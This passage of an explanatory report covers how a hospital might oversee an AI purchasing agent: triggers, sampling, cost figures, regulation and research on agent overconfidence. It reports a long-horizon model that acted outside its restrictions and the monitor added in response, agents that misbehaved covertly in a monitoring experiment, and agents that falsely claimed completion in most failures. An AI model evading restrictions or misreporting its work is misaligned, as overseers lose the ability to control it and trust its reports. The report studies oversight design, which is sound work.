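A trigger that examines one action at a time can miss a problem spread over several. The purchasing agent might place five orders of $400, each below a $500 limit, and commit the ward to spending $2,000. A running total would catch this, but other patterns need a reviewer that reads the whole trace.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes such a reviewer. During limited internal use, a model built for long tasks had acted outside its restrictions in ways earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs.

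It also added a monitor that watches the whole run for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can examine the work and let the session continue if the alarm was false.

Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. OpenAI made the first version of the safeguards cautious, then adjusted it to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

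OpenAI gives no detection or false alarm rates, so others can't tell how well the monitor would work for them. The monitor also looked for broken restrictions, so it might miss an order for withdrawn tubing, which may not break any. The hospital can still copy the replay test by running its triggers on past faulty orders. The hospital should be more careful about letting the user dismiss an alarm, since a nurse waiting for tubing has a reason to click "continue".

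### Missed events and ignored alarms

Adding triggers catches more errors but also raises more false alarms, which already outnumber true alarms when errors are rare. Suppose the hospital has 12 triggers and each wrongly stops 1% of sound runs. If their false alarms are independent, together they stop 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%, of sound runs. A buyer who sees that many false alarms will probably start dismissing alarms without reading them.

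The hospital can use past orders to choose a threshold. Suppose 300 orders last year were for more than three times the ward's usual quantity, and 12 of them were faulty. Of those 300, 60 were for more than five times the usual quantity, and nine of the 60 were faulty. Raising the threshold from three to five would avoid 240 reviews and save $4,800 at $20 each, but miss three faulty orders. Assuming reviewers would have caught all three, the change is worthwhile only if those orders would have cost less than $1,600 each on average.

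Only some signals need to stop the agent. An irreversible order should wait for an answer, but a slightly expensive run can go on a list for the buyer to read that afternoon. The hospital should also combine alarms that have a common cause, as Agent-MD does, so that one outdated list leads to one review instead of 40.

Selective review may find more than reviewing everything. Jarmak cites an experiment in which sending people only the cases a monitor had flagged raised the detection rate by about 15% compared with blanket review, at a 1% false alarm rate. The agents in that experiment were misbehaving covertly, so the gain may differ for honest mistakes.

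To find events that the triggers miss, the hospital should ask which trigger could have caught each error that a ward or a random sample reveals. It should test any new trigger on past orders, as it would any other new check.

### Why the agent's confidence is a weak trigger

Agents tend to be overconfident, so relying on them to call for help when they are unsure is not enough. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks, then asked another copy of each model how likely the finished work was to be correct.

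| Model | Average estimate of success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

A drop in confidence during a run was little better as a warning. Claude's average estimate of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, but it fell slightly more in the runs that succeeded. Asking the reviewing copy to look for bugs helped somewhat. The share of failed work that it rated at least 70% likely to be correct dropped from 72% to 45%. With GPT, however, this prompt lowered the estimates for good and bad work about equally.

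Li and colleagues found that an agent's confidence becomes informative only near the end of a run. They measured how often a successful run would receive a higher confidence score than a failed one, which would be 50% by guessing. The average was at most 60% halfway through and 85% at the end. Agents often changed their approach, so their earlier scores referred to work they had since abandoned. Li and colleagues therefore recommend using the final score to decide whether to start again. The purchasing agent should give its score after settling the order but before sending it.

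An agent's claim that it has finished the work is also unsafe to rely on. In one set of tests in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), agents that explicitly signalled completion did so falsely in 75.8% of their failures. A trigger that relied on those agents to report a problem would have missed at least three in four of their failures. The hospital can add a review when an agent's confidence is low, but high confidence should never be a reason to cancel a review that another trigger requires.

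Even an accurate estimate of the chance of failure doesn't show whether stepping in would help. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed simulated household tasks up to a chosen point, then compared letting the agent continue, handing over to an expert, and stopping. Where the predicted chance of failure was above 70%, handing over was best in 46% of cases and stopping in 48%.

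They then trained a controller on the results of these choices and tested it on 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 taking over when needed. The controller handed over fewer runs than a trigger based on predicted failure (35% instead of 48%), and more tasks succeeded (45% instead of 37%). The original agents used small models, and the method helped little on two sets of reasoning questions.

The hospital can apply the same idea without training anything, by recording whether each pause changed the result. If the cost alarm usually goes off after the tubing has shipped, the hospital should move that check earlier, even if the alarm is always right.

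## What does a complete review plan contain, and what do regulators require?

A complete review plan states, for each type of action the agent takes, which check comes before the action, how many finished runs people read, what triggers an extra review, who responds and how fast, and when the agent gains or loses freedom to act. Regulators mostly leave these choices, including how often to review, to the organisation that uses the agent.

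### Rules on how often to review

Most duties in the EU AI Act apply to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to monitor how it operates. Article 72 requires the provider, the company that supplies it, to collect and analyse data on its performance after release, and Article 73 requires reports of serious incidents. None of these articles specifies how often a person must review the system's work. Srikumar and Nguyen include the Act among the rules that assume organisations have monitoring tools that most don't yet have.

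An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 gives organisations more time to prepare. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The purchasing agent probably isn't high-risk, because the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include buying supplies. That would change if the hospital also used it to decide which emergency patients staff see first.

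The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including agents. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, lists two phases: oversight and risk management from October 2027, and controls throughout each system's life from October 2028. Institutions should match their controls to the risk and review them regularly, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* adds that basic policies are enough for uses such as proofreading emails, while credit decisions need much stricter controls. Neither newspaper reports a fixed interval for reviews. MAS plans to consult in 2027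 on whether agents need further guidance.

MAS had already published a framework for agents, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), in July 2026. Fintech News Singapore says it is for agents that act on their own, for example by making payments or approving credit. According to the law firm WongPartnership, it covers how an institution authorises an action, when a person steps in and what the institution records. SAFR therefore ties human review to particular actions. It is also voluntary, and another law firm, Baker McKenzie (2026), notes that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation.

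US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on statistical and financial models in April 2026. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the frequency of monitoring reports depends on the kind of model, how much the bank relies on it, and whether new data or methods have become available. The guidance isn't enforceable. It excludes generative and agentic AI because they are too new and changing too fast, but banks should still decide on suitable controls for them. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the OCC, another of the three regulators, announces a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents. It also repeats an earlier clarification that small community banks don't have to validate their models every year.

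The financial rules don't apply to a hospital, but one idea in the US guidance is useful for choosing reviewers. The guidance calls for "effective challenge" from people who have the expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing to get it changed. A buyer whose manager judges them by how quickly orders go out has the expertise but not the independence.

### The plan for the purchasing agent

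In *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, Amazon Web Services recommends sorting an agent's actions by impact and reversibility. Low-risk actions go ahead, medium-risk actions go ahead while someone is told, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for approval. This is a vendor's advice, not a tested result, but it suits the purchasing agent.

The table applies it with the intervals and triggers already set. In rows marked "then deputy", the system still cancels an unanswered request after two hours.

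| Type of action | Check before action | Sampling | Triggers | Reviewer | Response time | More or less autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up products, prices or stock | Software checks the age of each source | Part of every sampled run | Conflicting or expired source; same call three times with the same result | Buyer | Same day; any order based on it waits | Less if an outdated source reaches an order |
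| Repeat a returnable order, possible loss up to $1,250 | Software checks, then AI reviewer; nurse receives a summary | 20 finished runs a day, drawn at random from all types | AI reviewer's flag; over three times the usual quantity; complaint | Buyer | 30 minutes, then deputy | More after 300 clean reviews; less (40 sampled runs a day) if two days in five fail |
| Order a new or substitute product | Technician or senior nurse confirms that it suits the ward; buyer approves | Outcome check two weeks after delivery | Missing requirement; changed product, quantity or delivery date | Technician or nurse, then buyer | 30 minutes, then deputy; longer for a trial | Becomes a repeat order after a successful trial and outcome check |
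| Place an order with a possible loss above $1,250 | Buyer approves the exact order | Outcome check on each order | Any change after approval | Buyer | 30 minutes, then deputy | More only if the limit for that kind of order rises |
| Take a step nobody can undo | Buyer approves; ordering system refuses anything without a valid approval | Every case | Every case | Buyer | 30 minutes, then deputy | Never more; less means that the agent only drafts |
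| Rewrite order templates | Buyer approves the plan | Check about every six hours and at the end | Twice the usual cost; template changes a product | Buyer | Same day; new templates wait | Longer or shorter interval as the error rate changes |
| Act after a change to the model, prompt, tools or data | Replay of past faulty orders | Next 59 runs | The change itself | Buyer and whoever made the change | Before general use | Earlier freedom returns after 59 clean runs |

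The summary for the nurse might read "Tubing for your eight existing pumps, one set each, arriving Friday". She can read it in a few seconds, and she is the person most likely to notice if the agent has misread her request. Her silence shouldn't count as approval, because she may not have opened the message.

One daily sample can both measure the fault rate and check runs that the AI reviewer passed. If the AI reviewer flags 6.5% of runs, about 1,215 of the 1,300 runs that the buyer reads in a quarter will be unflagged. That is well above the 700 needed for a good chance of finding a fault the AI reviewer missed.

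The AWS guidance also recommends recording who made each decision, when and why, and watching how many requests are waiting. If the queue grows, the hospital should slow the agent down or add a reviewer, because otherwise the buyer will probably read less carefully to keep up.

### Widening and withdrawing autonomy

The hospital should give the agent more autonomy for one kind of order at a time. The $1,250 approval limit is based on a 2% fault rate. If the buyer reviews 300 glove orders and finds no faults, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.25%, because a review finds only 80% of faults. At that rate, a $20 review pays for itself when the possible loss exceeds 20/(0.0125 × 0.8), or $2,000. The hospital can therefore raise the limit to $2,000 for gloves, but not for tubing.

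If gloves make up a tenth of the daily sample, the buyer reads two glove orders a day and needs 150 working days to reach 300. The hospital can speed this up by reading extra glove orders, as long as it keeps them out of the agent's overall daily figures.

Withdrawing the agent's autonomy should take minutes. If a ward reports that an action may have caused harm, that type of action needs approval again on every ward until someone has found the cause. The agent stops completely after five failed days under tightened review. If its underlying model is replaced, it starts again at the original limits.

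### Staff hours and cost

The cost of review depends mainly on how many runs people have to read. Suppose the agent completes 10,000 runs in a quarter of 65 working days, and a buyer's time costs the hospital $60 an hour. Reviewing a flag or an approval takes 20 minutes, which gives the $20 per review used so far. Reviewing an ordinary sampled run takes ten minutes, because most are short and sound. In the table, 5% of runs need approval, and the quarter includes one 40-hour template job and one change to the system. The hospital should replace all these assumptions with its own measurements.

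| Work in one quarter | Number | Time for each | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the AI reviewer's flags | 650 | 20 minutes | 217 | $13,000 |
| Reading the daily sample | 1,300 | 10 minutes | 217 | $13,000 |
| Approving orders | 500 | 20 minutes | 167 | $10,000 |
| Checking the template job | 7 | 20 minutes | 2 | $140 |
| Reading runs after the system change | 59 | 10 minutes | 10 | $590 |
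| Updating rules and product lists | 13 weeks | 2 hours | 26 | $1,560 |
| Re-examining the whole deployment | 1 | 32 hours | 32 | $1,920 |
| Total (hours rounded) | | | 670 | $40,210 |

Review takes about 1.3 full-time staff in total, or $4 per run. If a buyer would have needed 15 minutes to handle each request without the agent, the agent saves 2,500 hours and review uses 670 of them. Somebody also has to be available throughout the day, because about 18 flags and approvals come in daily and each needs an answer within half an hour.

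A more accurate AI reviewer would save more than getting the buyer to work faster. Cutting its false alarms from 5% to 1% of sound runs would reduce the flags from 650 to 258 and save $7,840 a quarter. If the reviewer instead had the rates GLM-5.3 achieved on Sun and colleagues' software cases, it would catch fewer faults and give the buyer 1,676 flags to judge, adding about $20,500 a quarter.

### Where the 70 to 75% figure comes from

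Human oversight may account for most of the cost of running an agent, according to a widely repeated figure. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB writes that McKinsey found human oversight makes up 70 to 75% of the variable cost of running a banking customer-service agent. Readers could easily take this for a measurement of one bank's agent.

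The original source, McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off*, is less specific and gives the range for banking customer-service agents in general. It puts tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, at 20 to 25% of costs, excluding fixed costs such as servers and the data scientists who maintain the agent. The article describes no sample or method, so this is a consultancy's estimate. McKinsey expects tokens to matter much more for tasks that use a lot of computing, such as writing code.

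Even an accurate figure for people's share of the cost wouldn't show that review costs too much. If people account for 75% of the variable cost and tokens for 25%, halving the price of tokens raises people's share to 86%, even though they do no more reviewing. In the hospital example, if the agent and the AI reviewer together cost $1 per run, people account for 80% of the variable and review costs combined, but the agent saves far more of the buyers' time than its reviews take.

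McKinsey expects agents to save money even with substantial review. It assumes that risk and other experts would check 10 to 20% of runs when a bank takes on new customers, and in its illustrative calculation the cost per customer still falls from $50–150 to $10–30. The hospital's plan covers just under 20% of runs, counting both flagged and sampled ones, which is near the top of McKinsey's range for review.

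McKinsey also observes in the same article that agents in use often need adjusting every couple of days, which has a larger effect on the hospital's budget. If the hospital made 32 such changes in a quarter and read 59 runs after each, these reviews would cost about $18,900 instead of $590. Bundling the changes into one release a month would cut the cost to $1,770, but the hospital would still have to release and review urgent fixes separately.

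### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied how review holds up at a mid-sized software company when AI greatly increases the amount of work. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double each engineer's output within a year, measured by the number of merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which colleagues normally review before merging it. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

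The company reached its target in the tenth month. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from an average of 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI may not account for all of this increase. When He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same months, they estimated a gain of about 1.5 times. But reviewers had to handle the whole increase, whatever its cause.

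| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests in total | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
| People reviewing | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. In total, if 39% of the old volume and 21% of the new received a written comment, commented pull requests grew about 1.7 times, only slightly faster than the number of reviewers, while uncommented ones grew about fourfold. People seem to have kept reviewing carefully at about the same rate, and nearly all of the extra work went to software or to approval without comment.

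The company's figures showed no clear damage. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is some evidence that automated review was adequate. He and colleagues interpret it cautiously because these measures miss many defects, outages and later maintenance problems. A steady rate of returned orders would be equally weak evidence that the hospital's review was adequate.

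AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging, after adjusting for size, author and month, but they didn't go through more rounds of review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), however, cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code needed 11.8% more rounds than human-written code. Either way, reviewers spend extra time that a count of finished work leaves out.

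This was one company, with unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new projects, so other organisations may see smaller gains. Its experience still suggests that if the purchasing agent's workload triples while the hospital's number of buyers grows by only half, review will probably become thinner without anybody deciding that it should. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how much work people review and how thoroughly, and choosing in advance which changes can go ahead without human review. The hospital's table lists those changes, and its review targets should be in the same monthly report as the number of orders.

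### Does review defeat the purpose?

Critics of heavy review argue that an agent is supposed to save people time, so there is little point in having them check everything it does. Pan argues that requiring approval for everything can undo automation's efficiency gains. Reviewers may also already have too many alerts. Srikumar and Nguyen point to computer security teams, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and 71% report burnout. Storing a record of every step an agent takes can also become impractically expensive.

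But none of these writers concludes that people should stop reviewing. Pan wants review to depend on the value at stake, the effect on customers, the uncertainty and whether anyone can reverse the action. Srikumar and Nguyen likewise want heavy monitoring of high-stakes agents and lighter monitoring of the rest, and complain that what gets monitored currently depends on engineering budgets. As an example of the possible savings, they cite Anthropic's filters for harmful output, which originally added about 23% to computing costs. Anthropic cut that to about 1% by running a light check on everything and the expensive check only on what the light one flagged.

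They also answer a more basic objection, that limiting what an agent can do would be better than monitoring it. Limits are useful, and the hospital's ordering system enforces several, but people can only write limits for failures they have thought of. Monitoring is meant to catch the failures nobody predicted.

The case for matching review to risk seems right, but it has a serious weakness because it assumes that the hospital can tell in advance which orders are risky. A cheap order can cause costly damage, and one outdated list can spoil many routine orders at once. The daily sample therefore draws from all types of action. If it keeps finding costly faults among the routine orders, the hospital has put the wrong orders in that row.

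Pan also says an organisation should be able to explain which risk each checkpoint controls. If the buyer gives 500 approvals in a quarter without changing anything, the hospital should first test the buyer with planted errors. If the buyer catches them, the hospital can consider raising the limit.

### When the hospital shouldn't use the agent

The agent is worth using only if the time it saves is worth more than the combined cost of running it, reviewing its work and the faults that review fails to stop. In the example, it saves $150,000 of buyers' time a quarter, while running it costs $10,000 and review costs about $40,200. If 56 of the 200 faulty runs get through, because the AI reviewer misses them or the buyer dismisses the flag, they cost another $16,800 at an average loss of $300 each. The hospital is then about $83,000 better off, before counting the mistakes buyers would have made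 on their own. That gain would disappear if the average fault that got through cost more than about $1,800.

A smaller hospital might do worse, because about $17,200 of the review cost is the same however many orders there are, mostly because a useful sample needs the same number of runs. Each run contributes about $10 towards that after its own costs, so the agent breaks even at about 1,700 runs a quarter, or 26 a day. Below that, the hospital could cut the sample to five runs a day, which would lower the break-even point to about 750 runs a quarter. It would then take about four times as long to notice that the agent had become worse, and if it can't accept that delay, it shouldn't use the agent.

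The same comparison applies to each type of action. An order that needs approval costs $20 to review and $1 to run. If a buyer could place it alone in 15 minutes, at a cost of $15, using the agent adds $6. If the buyer would need an hour to compare suppliers, the agent saves $39. So the hospital may be right to use the agent for complicated purchases and have people handle simple ones that need approval.

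If a mistaken order could injure a patient and no check beforehand would reliably catch the mistake, the agent shouldn't place that order, however much time it would save. The hospital also shouldn't justify using the agent by reviewing less than the plan requires, because the wards would then have to deal with the mistakes that went uncaught. In these cases the agent can still collect prices and draft the order, and a buyer who knows the ward can check the facts and place it.
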